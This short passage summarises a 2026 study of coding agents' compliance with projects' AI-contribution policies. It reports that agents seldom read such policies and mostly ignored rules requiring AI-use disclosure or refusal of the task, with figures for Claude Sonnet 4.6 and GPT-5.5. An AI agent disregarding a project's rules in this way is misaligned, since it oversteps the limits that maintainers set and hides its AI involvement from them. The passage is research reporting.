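Rules of this kind need to be in the context from the start, because agents may not look for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents opened the file with a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. When the prompt quoted the rule that contributors must disclose their use of AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rose from 37% to 77%. But when it quoted a rule that required the agent to refuse the task, three of the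 four agents never complied, and GPT-5.5 complied only 10% of the time.
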